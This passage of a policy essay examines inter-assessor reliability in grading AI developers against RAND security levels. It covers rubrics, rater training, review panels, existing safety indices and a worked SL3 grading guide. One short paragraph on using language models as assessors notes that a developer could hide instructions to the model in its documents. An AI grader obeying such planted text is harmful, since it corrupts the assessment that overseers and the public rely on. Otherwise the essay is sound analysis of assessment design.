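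Measuring how far self-assessments, private assessments and government assessments differ would require comparing grades for the same contractors at about the same time. GAO's 2026 report instead examined the department's planning, training and help for small companies. The suspension creates an opportunity for such a comparison, because the department is carrying out some government assessments while most contractors grade themselves. If the department assessed a random sample of those contractors, hid their own grades from the government assessors and published the differences for each requirement, it would show which of the 110 requirements people grade differently even with written objectives. SL3 borrows the same requirements, so the results would apply almost directly to AI developers.

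## Evidence on rubrics, training and reconciliation

The US defence scheme breaks its requirements into 320 written objectives, yet its assessors gave two grades that auditors at the same assessments rejected. A scheme can also give assessors a rubric, train them on common cases, or have colleagues review and discuss their grades. Researchers have tested these remedies mostly on teachers marking student work, managers appraising staff and accountants auditing companies, so their likely effect on how consistently assessors judge RAND's measures is an inference.

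### Rubrics

A rubric is a written guide that states what evidence earns each grade. *A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) divides it into criteria, a description of each level of quality, and a rule for turning the judgments into a score. RAND's benchmarks supply criteria, but they rarely describe what would earn "partly met", and it is unclear how to combine the grades.

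Jonsson and Svingby's 2007 review of 75 studies is usually cited for the claim that rubrics make grading more reliable. They concluded that rubrics can do this, especially rubrics that are specific to the topic and come with examples or training. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) cite that review but warn that simply introducing a rubric may not make assessment effective.

Agreement between raters using rubrics varies widely across studies. Reddy and Andrade describe two researchers who graded 100 student speeches with a rubric and got an intraclass correlation of 0.96. They also describe a study by Oakleaf, in which 25 raters in groups of five graded 75 pieces of student work with a kappa of 0.41. Part of the gap comes from the use of different statistics. But two colleagues who run a study together have also had time to align their standards, so Oakleaf's figure is probably closer to what strangers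 would achieve with a new rubric. Neither figure shows how much the rubric improved agreement, which would require a comparison with people grading without one.

Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh (2023) came close to that comparison in *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?*. They randomly divided 36 untrained university students into three groups, and each student rated 34 letters by primary school pupils. One group marked each letter out of ten for overall quality, with a short list of qualities in mind. Another ticked off 15 yes-or-no features, such as whether the letter had a formal salutation. The third compared each letter with five example letters, each with a fixed score and an explanation of why it deserved it. Such examples are called anchors because they tie points on the scale to something every rater can see.

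| | Overall impression | Checklist | Example letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation due to raters' differing strictness | 35% | 8% | 8% |
| Reliability of one rater, ignoring strictness | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Reliability of one rater, counting strictness | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The last two rows follow from Bouwer and colleagues' published variances. For overall impressions, real differences between letters on the same task made up 33% of the variation, differences in assessors' strictness 35% and erratic disagreement 26%. Reliability is therefore 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.26) = 0.56 if strictness is left out and 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.26 + 0.35) = 0.35 if it is included.

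The checklist and the examples removed most of the difference in strictness between raters but barely reduced erratic disagreement. Bouwer and colleagues' reliability test did not count differences in strictness, which is probably why it showed no significant difference between the methods. Strictness matters for security levels because each level has a fixed threshold, so the last row is the relevant one. The percentages are rough because only four to seven raters used each method on each of the two writing tasks.

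### Why specific criteria and examples help

A general description in a rubric often replaces one vague word with another. If a rubric explains that "stringent" remote work policies are "robust and comprehensive", each assessor still has to decide where the threshold lies. A specific criterion sets the threshold, for example by requiring that unapproved devices cannot connect. Where nobody can write such a rule, an example helps because the assessor only has to decide whether the developer's policy is better or worse than the one in the example. *A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking*, by Ellison, likewise notes that rubrics are better at creating shared standards when people use them together with examples.

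Examples help assessors less when they are grading a different kind of work from the examples. In a second experiment, Bouwer and colleagues had ten raters use example letters of complaint to score other complaints and then letters of advice. With one set of examples, the reliability of a single rater fell from about 0.70 on complaints about a different promotion to about 0.51 on letters of advice. With the other set, the fall was smaller and could have been chance. Raters always scored the letters of advice last, so tiredness may explain some of the decline. Still, an example of a good patching record probably won't help assessors grade a security team's veto.

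A rubric written for one population may also not suit another. Reddy and Andrade describe a university that borrowed another university's rubric for literature reviews in master's theses. Raters at the borrowing university consistently scored the same samples higher than raters at the original one did. The rubric was designed for students finishing their theses, but the borrowing university's students were just starting theirs. A rubric written for a developer with thousands of employees could cause the same problem at a start-up, with each assessment firm making its own unwritten allowance for the company's size.

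The layout of a rubric matters too. After studying a large writing test, Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) doubted whether a rubric can validly assess complex skills if its criteria all have matching sets of levels. A uniform grid makes it easy to form one impression and repeat the same grade down the page. Bouwer and colleagues cite think-aloud research in which raters using a rubric relied on their general impression even when scoring separate features. RAND's measures may therefore need different numbers of grades, with two for whether a network protocol is on and more for how well a team is staffed. Nothing in the SPICE trials suggests that using fewer grades for every measure would help.

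Rubrics mainly reduce disagreement over what a requirement means and where its threshold lies. They won't reduce disagreement that arises because two assessors examined different servers, unless the rubric also specifies what to sample.

### Training on common cases

In frame-of-reference training, raters practise on the same cases and compare their grades with experts' scores. The trainer reads out the scale and describes what would earn each grade. Trainees then watch a recording of somebody at work and write their ratings on a board. After they discuss the differences, the trainer explains which score each aspect deserved and why. A session can take as little as 45 minutes. Security assessors could train the same way with a file of policies, logs and interview transcripts.

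Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared frame-of-reference training with three other methods, in which raters learned about common errors, what each category covered, or how to observe and record behaviour. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated the analysis with over four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate, meaning closer to experts' scores.

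But it improved some kinds of accuracy more than others. One of the largest gains was in Borman's differential accuracy, which correlates a rater's scores with the experts' scores across the people rated. A correlation isn't affected by how strict a rater is overall, so a rater who scored everyone exactly one grade too low would get a perfect score.

*Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency* reports that examiners of spoken English became more consistent in how they ranked speakers, presumably because of training, but their differences in strictness grew. A scheme that trains assessors should therefore compare both their average grades and their rankings on the same cases.

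The content of the training also affects the result. Hauenstein and McCusker (2017), in *Rater training*, tested the components of training separately, with a more demanding control group than earlier studies had used. Repeated practice made raters more accurate, and feedback increased the gain. Teaching raters the standard made them agree more with one another, but no more accurate than the control group. A day of slides on what RAND means by "advanced" could likewise make assessors' grades more consistent without making them more accurate.

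The size of the benefit varies widely. Reddy and Andrade report research by Boulet and colleagues on 61,497 ratings of notes that medical graduates had written about patients. Disagreement between raters accounted for 76% of the variation in scores in a pilot, and 12% after the organisers doubled the length of training. This was a before-and-after comparison, and the organisers had also been changing the rubric, so the longer training may not explain the whole drop. Even with the longer training, reliability was only 0.71 when differences in raters' strictness were ignored and 0.65 when they were counted.

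In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training. The surgeons then used four assessment tools to judge trainees' stitching and knot tying, and the training had no significant effect. Surgeons may already agree on what makes a good knot, which would leave little for training to improve. The sample may also have been too small to reveal a modest benefit.

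Frame-of-reference training needs expert scores, but experts disagree about RAND's higher levels. If a panel decides that quarterly searches for intruders aren't "frequent" enough, trainees will learn that decision, whether or not it is a good one. Disagreement also makes practice cases hard to choose. Bouwer and colleagues chose example letters on which their judges had agreed closely, which makes for clear anchors. But assessors disagree most about borderline developers, so training also needs some borderline cases, with a record of how the panel decided them.

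### Second review and group discussion

Some disagreement will remain after any rubric or training, and audit firms deal with it by having people check or discuss one another's work. *Group judgment and decision making in auditing* (Trotman, Bauer and Humphreys, 2015) reviews experiments on seniors' reviews of juniors' files, brainstorming about possible fraud during planning, and consultation within firms.

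These practices would address different problems in a security assessment. Brainstorming happens before anyone collects evidence, so it can widen the range of systems a team examines. Consulting a colleague can settle what a requirement means. A reviewer of the finished file can catch a grade that doesn't follow from the evidence, but not a problem on a server that the first assessor never examined.

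Discussion can also remove some individual biases. *An Analysis of Group Influences on Going Concern Auditor Judgments* (2003) reports an experiment in which experienced auditors judged whether a company could stay in business. Individuals gave too much weight to the evidence they read last, but this bias largely disappeared when auditors decided in groups. Discussion might similarly help a team of security assessors if only some of them had their last interview with an unusually persuasive engineer.

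Neither discussion nor averaging removes a bias that everyone shares. If assessors' individual departures are independent, the typical error of an average of n assessors is

√(shared bias² + individual spread² / n)

In a hypothetical case, a panel sets the limit for "frequent" updates at 21 days. Assessors who learned the job at ordinary companies set it at 28 days on average, with a standard deviation of six days. One assessor's typical error is √(7² + 6²), or 9.2 days. Averaging four assessors reduces it to 7.6 days, and averaging 25 reduces it to 7.1. Adding more assessors would make the average look increasingly precise, but the error would never fall below the seven-day difference between their mean and the panel's limit.

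Majority voting can lower accuracy if most assessors are wrong, as they were about Scope for the two web attacks in the CVSS survey. A single participant had about a 40% chance of being right, but a majority vote of three would be right only about 35% of the time.

The benefit of a second assessor also depends on how much weight each view gets. If two assessors have equally large individual errors, weighting their views equally halves the variance of those errors. If the lead assessor's view counts for 80%, the variance falls by only 32%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the junior assessor always defers, the grade is the lead's alone, even though both have signed the file.

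How assessors discuss a case can also affect the outcome. In an audit experiment, partners' final risk assessments reflected their staff's attitudes to risk more strongly when the group talked until it agreed than when people only exchanged written reasons. Written exchanges may therefore work better where the aim is to get a second opinion without pressure to agree, though they could also make it easier for a lead assessor to ignore a junior who is right.

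Researchers have less evidence on whole teams than on individuals. In a later review of research on audit teams, Cameran and colleagues found the literature fragmented because few researchers had treated the team as their main subject.

### Measuring agreement before assessors confer

Assessors who meet to settle their grades end up agreeing on everything because that is the purpose of the meeting. One pair might have started with the same grade on 95 of 100 measures and another pair on 60, but both would submit 100 shared grades. Only the grades they recorded before the meeting show how often each pair initially agreed.

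A scheme should therefore have each assessor record grades and reasons before seeing anyone else's, and keep those records unchanged after the meeting. The reasons for later changes can show whether a dispute came from the wording or from evidence that only one assessor had requested. If junior assessors nearly always give way without new evidence, the agreed grades mostly reflect seniority.

Trainees may agree closely on the practice cases only because they remember the trainer's answers, so a test of the training should use cases they haven't discussed.

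Grading every measure twice is expensive, but a random sample of measures from one developer won't give a precise agreement rate. If two assessors agreed on 16 of 20 sampled measures, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 58% to 92%, and it would be wider if some measures depended on the same evidence. Pooling results from several developers would narrow the interval and show which measures assessors repeatedly disagree on.

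Even then, the figures would describe individual assessors. The SPICE trials never tested the reconciled verdict, which would require a second team working separately.

### Language models as assessors

A language model could act as a second assessor at far lower cost. Current models can read a remote work policy, compare it with a requirement and explain a grade. This largely answers the objection Bouwer and colleagues made in 2023, when they dismissed automatic essay scoring because software could measure features such as grammar and cohesion but couldn't adequately judge meaning. Models can also grade a hundred measures without tiring.

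A model that gives the same answer on repeated runs is consistent but not necessarily correct. If it misreads "frequent" as "at least once a year", it can grade an annual search for intruders as met in 20 out of 20 runs. Five independent human assessors who are each right 80% of the time would produce a correct majority about 94% of the time, but a model that is right on 80% of measures and always repeats its answers will still be right on 80% however many times it is run.

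Rewording the instructions or reordering the documents is a better check, because it can reveal that a grade depended on something irrelevant. Using a different model may also help, but two models trained on similar text could share a misreading.

If two assessment firms draft their grades with the same language model, they will agree more often even if neither has become more accurate. Studies of inter-assessor reliability should therefore record which tools each assessor used, and compare grades assigned before anyone saw the model's draft.

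A fair test would give the model and several human assessors the same evidence, have each grade it alone, and report agreement separately for "met" and "unmet". Without separate figures, a model that grades every measure "met" could show high agreement with the humans at a developer that satisfies most measures. Comparing the human assessors with each other would show how much disagreement is normal. To test correctness as well, the organisers could plant known faults in the evidence, such as a server that appears in the network logs but not in the inventory, and count how many the model and the humans find.

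Such a test would still cover only what is in the file. The model's judgment depends on which documents it is given, and the developer has an interest in that choice. The developer may also write its policies to suit the model, or hide instructions to the model in the text. If the model is the developer's own product, the developer has a further conflict of interest. An outside assessor should therefore choose the model and control what it receives.

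### When assessors agree on the wrong thing

The main objection to detailed criteria is that they encourage assessors to agree on what is easy to count and overlook real weaknesses. A rubric could define "Frequent compromise assessment" as at least 12 reports a year. Two assessors would count the same 12 reports and both write "met", even if the reports covered only office laptops, not the machines that hold the weights.

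Rezaei and Lovorn found something similar in education. They had people grade one of two invented answers. One was well written but didn't fully answer the question, while the other answered it fully but had many spelling and grammar mistakes. Even with a rubric, the graders' marks depended more on the mechanics of the writing than on the content.

Bouwer and colleagues' checklist may have had a related problem. If two methods measure the same quality, their scores should correlate almost perfectly after correcting for random error. The checklist's corrected correlation with the example-letter method was 0.93 on one writing task but only 0.73 on the other, where the correlation between example letters and overall impressions was 0.96. Raters using the checklist were about as reliable as those using example letters, but on the second task they seem to have been measuring something slightly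 different.

The trade-off can be put in numbers. Leaving aside constant differences in strictness, the correlation between grades and actual security is

c × √R

where R is the reliability of the grades and c is the correlation between what they consistently measure and actual security. The values of R and c in this table are invented:

| | R | c | One assessor | Average of three assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
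| Broad judgment | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Narrow checklist | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The assessors with the checklist agree far more, but their grades reflect security less accurately. Adding assessors makes the broad judgments much more accurate because it averages out random error. It barely improves the checklist grades, because their error comes mainly from measuring the wrong thing.

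*A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) examined 27 critical publications and found that, with a few exceptions, the evidence behind the criticisms was neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. They may still be right, particularly about security, where attackers look for weaknesses that a checklist leaves out. But the lack of strong evidence suggests that the problem is particular criteria more than the practice of writing criteria down.

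Explicit criteria can also cover results. Instead of counting reports, an assessor could have someone leave harmless traces of an intruder on randomly chosen machines and check whether the developer's next search finds them. If the search misses a tenth of a large fleet, this test would expose the gap about 27% of the time with three planted traces and about 65% of the time with ten. Two assessors who run the test may get different results by chance, so it could reduce agreement while improving validity. It also costs more than reading reports, and a developer may reasonably object to anyone tampering with the machines that run its models.

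Assessors can't test every measure this way. For example, nobody can safely stage a dangerous product decision to see whether the security team will veto it. An assessor could instead examine a random sample of past decisions that the security team objected to, and record what happened to each.

A rubric can also let assessors record exceptions. The assessor gives the grade that the criteria require, then explains in a separate field why that grade is misleading and cites supporting evidence. The government assessors who passed a two-person firm without a written limit on inactive accounts were in effect making an exception, but they recorded it in the grade. If they had written "not met" and added that the missing rule posed little risk at a firm of that size, the auditors would have had no grade to dispute, and readers would have learned both that the rule was missing and why the assessors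 thought it mattered little.

Allowing exceptions reintroduces judgment, and assessors will differ over when to use them. But recording the exceptions makes those differences visible and countable. If assessors record an exception for the same measure at most of the developers they visit, the criterion is probably wrong and should be rewritten.

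## A grading guide for RAND's measures, worked through

Several groups already grade AI developers on safety or security. Most work from public documents, and only some publish how often their graders agreed.

### Existing grades for AI developers

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed a way to grade the policies in which AI companies explain how they will keep severe risks acceptable. Graders give each policy a letter from A to F on seven criteria, such as its credibility and how closely outsiders scrutinise it, with 21 indicators to guide them. Words of degree separate the grades. An A requires effort "clearly commensurate with the stakes", a B effort that "appears commensurate", and a C effort "just short of commensurate". Alaga and colleagues acknowledged that graders might struggle to tell the six grades apart and might score inconsistently.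 They gave sample grades only for hypothetical policies, so they could not report how well graders agreed. One method they suggested, a survey of ideally more than 20 experts, would show how much grades vary on each criterion.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria, with overall scores ranging from 8% to 34%. One researcher scored three of the four parts of the rubric and another scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed everything, and the group revised the scores until few disagreements remained. Readers can check any of the 780 scores against the published reasons, but they can't tell how often a second person working alone would have given the same score. The researchers accepted that reasonable evaluators might disagree, for instance over whether a policy "partially" addresses a criterion (25%) or "moderately" addresses it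 (50%).

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* uses more graders. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators and deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute publishes the average and keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a company with an average of C received seven Cs, or three As, three Fs and a C.

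Other researchers have had two people score separately and published the result. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) and its successor, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, score what companies disclose about their models. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked whether 16 companies had publicly shown that they kept promises made in 2023 and 2024. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) covers security controls in software repositories.

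| Grading | Scores compared | Scale | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* | 1,000 | Yes or no | 85.2% |
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | 1,300 | Points per indicator | 89.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | 480 | Yes or no | 75.6% |
| *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* | 30 | 0 to 3 | 60.0% |

The 2023 transparency scores had a kappa of 0.67, which implies that chance would have produced about 55% agreement. Wang and colleagues gave a "yes" in 53% of their final scores. If each scorer initially said "yes" at about that rate, they would have agreed half the time by chance, and their kappa would be about 0.51.

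Wang and colleagues blamed much of their disagreement on the vague wording of the promises. One was a general commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams", which left the scorers to decide what would prove it. They also wrote their detailed criteria as disagreements came up during scoring, so the 75.6% figure partly reflects an unfinished rubric.

Three of their 30 questions concerned the security of model weights, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on all three. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It doesn't show that the weights were poorly protected, because a developer has good reasons to keep its defences private.

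The study of software repositories comes closest to grading a developer against RAND's list. Two assessors used a rubric and a list of admissible evidence to score the same 30 controls. They gave the same score to 18 and were one step apart on 11. Weighted kappa was 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic ones. One recurring problem was that a project's documents described a security scan, but nothing in the software forced the scan to run. The assessors could reasonably differ over how much credit to give a stated intention, so a rubric for RAND's measures should specify this in advance.

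Outside assessors may soon see more than public documents. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Reuters reported that the deadline applies to six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The companies may therefore have to choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

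### The wording of the SL5 standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a detailed attempt to turn one of RAND's levels into requirements. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with government specialists and security staff from AI companies, published this preliminary draft in March 2026. It covers only what a developer must plan years ahead, such as secure buildings and chips. The task force built it on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls with blanks for each organisation to fill in. The draft fills in some of these blanks and leaves the rest to the developer.

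| Subject | RAND | *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | Judgment that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaving the most protected systems | SL5: at most 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network | A hardware limit that makes theft of the weights "infeasible within acceptable time scales" | How long is acceptable |
| Independent protection | SL5: eight layers, each believed to hold if all the others fail | Two encryption devices from different manufacturers on each link between sites | Very little |
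| Repeat screening of staff | SL3: every six months for people with access to the weights | Every 13 months for people in the most sensitive roles | How thorough the screening must be |

The draft gives assessors less guidance on data limits than RAND does, though there is a good reason to avoid a fixed number. At 50 gigabytes a month, a thief could remove a 1-terabyte model in 20 months but would need almost 17 years for a 10-terabyte one. A limit tied to the model's size protects both if it is set well. The task force lists the right thresholds as an open question. The draft also leaves blank how often a developer must test whether data can escape.

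The rule on encryption devices is much easier to grade than RAND's rule on layers, because an assessor can read the manufacturers' names. But it also covers less, since two manufacturers might buy the same faulty chip, and their devices would then satisfy the rule but fail together.

The draft's screening interval is clear but weak. A developer that rescreens its most trusted staff every 13 months meets it, but misses the interval RAND set two levels lower.

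It also matters who does the grading. Under the draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits its secure buildings. In an appendix, the task force asks whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

### Four SL3 measures rewritten

The guide below illustrates how an assessment scheme could rewrite four of RAND's SL3 measures. It is unofficial and untested. A dagger (†) marks every threshold that RAND does not supply.

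A few rules apply to all four measures. "Weight systems" means the machines that store or run the weights, the machines that hold their encryption keys, and the computers from which staff administer either. A written policy or an interview counts as evidence only if records or a test support it. Assessors choose machines at random from network logs, because the developer's own inventory may be incomplete. The standard sample is 60†, which gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fault if 5% of a large fleet is faulty. If there are fewer than 60 machines, assessors check them all.

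RAND doesn't elaborate on searches for intruders, so nearly everything in this version is new:

| | Frequent compromise assessment |
|---|---|
| Scope | All weight systems |
| Evidence | Every search report from the past 12 months†, with the date, the machines searched, the signs of intrusion sought and any follow-up |
| Sample | 60† machines, which the assessor looks up in the latest report |
| Met | No more than 31 days† between searches, and the latest search covered every sampled machine |
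| Partly met | Falls short of "met", but with no more than 92 days† between searches and no more than three† sampled machines missed |
| Unmet | Anything less |
| Alternative control | Continuous monitoring of all weight systems earns "met" if it detects a harmless test intrusion within one day† |

The 31-day limit is modelled on RAND's example of monthly sweeps for unauthorised devices, which are also searches for something an intruder has left behind. The analogy is loose, since a thief already in the network may need only days to copy the weights. An expert panel could defend a weekly limit equally well, but would have to weigh the cost of 52 forensic searches a year.

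For software updates, RAND supplies the main figures:

| | Very frequent software updates |
|---|---|
| Scope | All weight systems, other production systems and staff devices, including their firmware |
| Definitions | An update is critical if the vendor rates it so or attackers already exploit the flaw. The clock starts when the vendor releases it |
| Evidence | Vendors' release dates, installation records, and logs of when the network blocked a device |
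| Sample | 60† random pairs, each consisting of one device and one critical update from the past 12 months† |
| Met | In every pair, the device installed the update within two days (staff devices) or seven days (production systems), or lost access until it did |
| Partly met | One to three† devices were late and kept their access, but installed the update within 14 days† |
| Unmet | Anything less |
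| Alternative control | Blocking the flawed feature by the same deadline, if a tester confirms that attackers can't reach it |

This version turns RAND's example deadlines into limits. It also fully applies RAND's requirement, which a hurried reader might skip, that the developer deny access to anything that is not up to date. A developer can therefore postpone an update during a long training run, but must disconnect the machine or block the flaw in the meantime.

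RAND describes the red team's access in some detail but gives no figure for its funding, no test for "elite" and no interval between exercises:

| | Advanced red-teaming |
|---|---|
| Scope | The interfaces to the weights, the login systems that protect them, and any route by which an employee could reach them |
| Evidence | The contract and fee, the testers' track records, a log of the access they requested and received, and their full report |
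| Sample | The whole of the latest exercise, plus a retest of five† serious flaws that the developer says it has fixed |
| Met | Within the past 12 months†, an outside team with a budget of at least $500,000† tested everything in scope. At least two† members had a public record of finding serious flaws. The team had the system's design and code, employee credentials and any other access it requested for testing. Every retested fix works |
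| Partly met | The team was from outside and had the design, code and credentials, but the exercise missed one of the other conditions |
| Unmet | Anything less |
| Alternative control | A government team counts as an outside team. The developer's own staff do not |

The budget is half the $1 million that RAND's SL3 attackers may spend, because a red team that starts with the code and an employee's login skips much of the attackers' work. The exact fraction is a guess. The fee is an imperfect sign of quality, since the same money buys more working days in some countries than in others. Requiring a public record would exclude a tester who spent 20 years finding flaws for an intelligence agency and could never publish them.

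The measure on layers needs a test of independence:

| | Two independent security layers |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every approved route to a copy of the weights |
| Evidence | A map of the accounts, software and keys on which each layer depends, and a separate test report for each layer |
| Sample | None. The assessor checks every route, because a thief needs only one |
| Met | On every route, the two layers share no administrator account, software product or encryption key. Within the past 12 months†, testers with full control of either layer failed to get past the other in five† working days |
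| Partly met | The layers share nothing on that list and no tester got past one, but some tests are missing, too short or out of date |
| Unmet | The layers share something on the list, or a tester got past one and the developer hasn't shown that its fix works |
| Alternative control | Any barrier can be a layer, including a locked room, if it passes the same test |

Giving testers control of one layer shows whether the other can stop them on its own. However, five days is far less than the months a criminal group might spend.

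### One developer, graded twice

A fictional developer with 600 employees wants to reach SL3. Two experienced assessors receive the same file on it. Assessor A asks whether each practice is sensible for a company of this kind. Assessor B reads the text strictly and resolves doubts against the developer.

| Measure | Evidence in the file | Grades from the original text | Grades with the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
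| Compromise assessment | An outside firm searches all weight systems every six weeks | A: met. B: unmet | Both: partly met |
| Software updates | Devices install 3% of critical updates late but within 12 days, and keep their access meanwhile | A: met. B: unmet | Both: usually partly met |
| Red-teaming | A qualified outside team with $600,000 had the code and credentials, but had to test a copy of the server that holds the encryption keys | A: met. B: unmet | A: met. B: partly met |
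| Independent layers | A restricted interface and a hardware limit on output both pass their tests. One engineer administers both, through separate accounts | A: met. B: unmet | Both: met |

A considers six weeks frequent for an expensive forensic search, and B wants one every week. With the guide, they only have to compare 42 days with the two limits. A smaller dispute remains over one report, a single page from an automated scan, which B doesn't think counts as a search. If B is right, the longest gap is 84 days. The grade is "partly met" either way, but the dispute would affect the grade of a developer with monthly searches.

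On updates, the assessors now agree about the rule but can still disagree by chance. If each draws a separate sample of 60 from a large number of device and update pairs, and 3% of all pairs are late, the probabilities are:

| Late pairs in the sample | Grade | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | Met | 16% |
| One to three | Partly met | 73% |
| Four or more | Unmet | 11% |

Two assessors would give different grades about 42% of the time. Sharing one sample would make them agree without making the grade more accurate. It would be better to export the full installation records, compare them with the network logs to find missing devices, and grade the overall rate. The guide would then need limits for that rate instead of for a sample.

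The red-teaming grades still differ. The team asked to attack the live key server, but the developer offered a copy instead because a mistake could have locked everyone out of the weights. A thinks an exact copy has the same flaws, so the team could test what it needed to. B points out that the copy had none of the live server's user accounts, and attackers often get in through forgotten accounts. Both positions are reasonable. The scheme's owner could add a rule that a copy counts only if the testers confirm that its accounts and settings match, but other developers will come up with arrangements that nobody anticipated.

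The grades for the two layers are the most worrying, because the assessors agree on the wrong answer. B originally objected that one engineer could switch off both protections, which was a good objection because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders. But the guide lists shared accounts, software and keys, not shared people, so B now has to write "met". Adding "person" to the list would change both grades to "unmet". If the assessors had recorded only their grades, the scheme's owner would have seen perfect agreement on this measure and had no reason to look for the gap.

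The guide helps more with the overall verdict than the individual grades suggest. From the original text, A would find that the developer meets all four measures and B that it meets none. With the guide, they agree that it hasn't reached SL3, because both grade the searches for intruders as only partly met. The developer also learns that searching every month would change that grade.

### A trial to measure the gain

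The fictional file shows how the guide works, but its facts are chosen to expose disagreements. Measuring how much a guide like this helps would take a trial with many assessors and many files.

The organisers could recruit 24 assessors and randomly divide them into two groups. Both groups would receive RAND's full descriptions of the four measures, and one would also receive the guide. Every assessor would grade the same 20 evidence files alone. At 15 minutes per measure, this would take each person 20 hours. Most files should describe systems close to the SL3 threshold. Both groups should spend the same time practising on a separate file, or the group with the guide might do better merely because it had more preparation.

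The organisers would then calculate weighted kappa for each measure in each group, before anyone discusses the grades. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) recommends this for people who score countries' AI policies. The organisers should fix the weights in advance, and also publish the spread of grades and a second kappa that only distinguishes "met" from all other grades.

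Twenty files are too few to estimate agreement between any single pair of assessors precisely. If two assessors agree on 14 files for one measure, and chance would produce 40% agreement, their unweighted kappa is 0.5, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Averaging kappa across the 66 pairs in each group of 12 gives a steadier figure, though less steady than 66 independent pairs would give, because all the pairs graded the same files and each assessor belongs to 11 pairs. Adding files would reduce the uncertainty that comes from sharing files, and adding assessors would reduce the uncertainty that comes from overlapping pairs.

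To find out whether the grades are right, the organisers need systems that somebody can attack. They could build 20 versions of a test network, each with a dummy file in place of the weights, and write the evidence files from those. A new red team that hasn't seen the grades would then attack them. Each measure needs its own check:

| Measure | Result that would support a grade of "met" |
|---|---|
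| Compromise assessment | The next search finds the traces that the attackers left |
| Software updates | The attackers find no flaw that an overdue critical update would have fixed |
| Red-teaming | The attackers find no serious flaw that the earlier red team missed |
| Independent layers | Attackers with control of one layer can't get past the other |

This part is expensive because people would have to play the developer's staff, run the searches and carry out an earlier red-team exercise on each network. If the organisers can afford attacks on only some of the 20 networks, they should choose those at random. A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one, because a real criminal group could keep trying for months.

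For each group of assessors, the organisers would count how often systems graded "met" failed their checks. Suppose the guide raises kappa from 0.4 to 0.7. If the systems graded "met" also fail less often, the guide has improved the grades. If they fail just as often, the assessors have become more consistent but not more accurate. If they fail more often, the scheme's owner should withdraw the guide and look for gaps like the one about shared engineers.

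The next test could use real developers. Each of the six companies now due to hire auditors could give the same evidence file to its auditor and a second firm, have both grade these four measures separately, and publish how often they agreed. That would produce only 24 pairs of grades, too few for a reliable kappa on any one measure, but enough to show whether disagreements as wide as those between A and B occur in practice.
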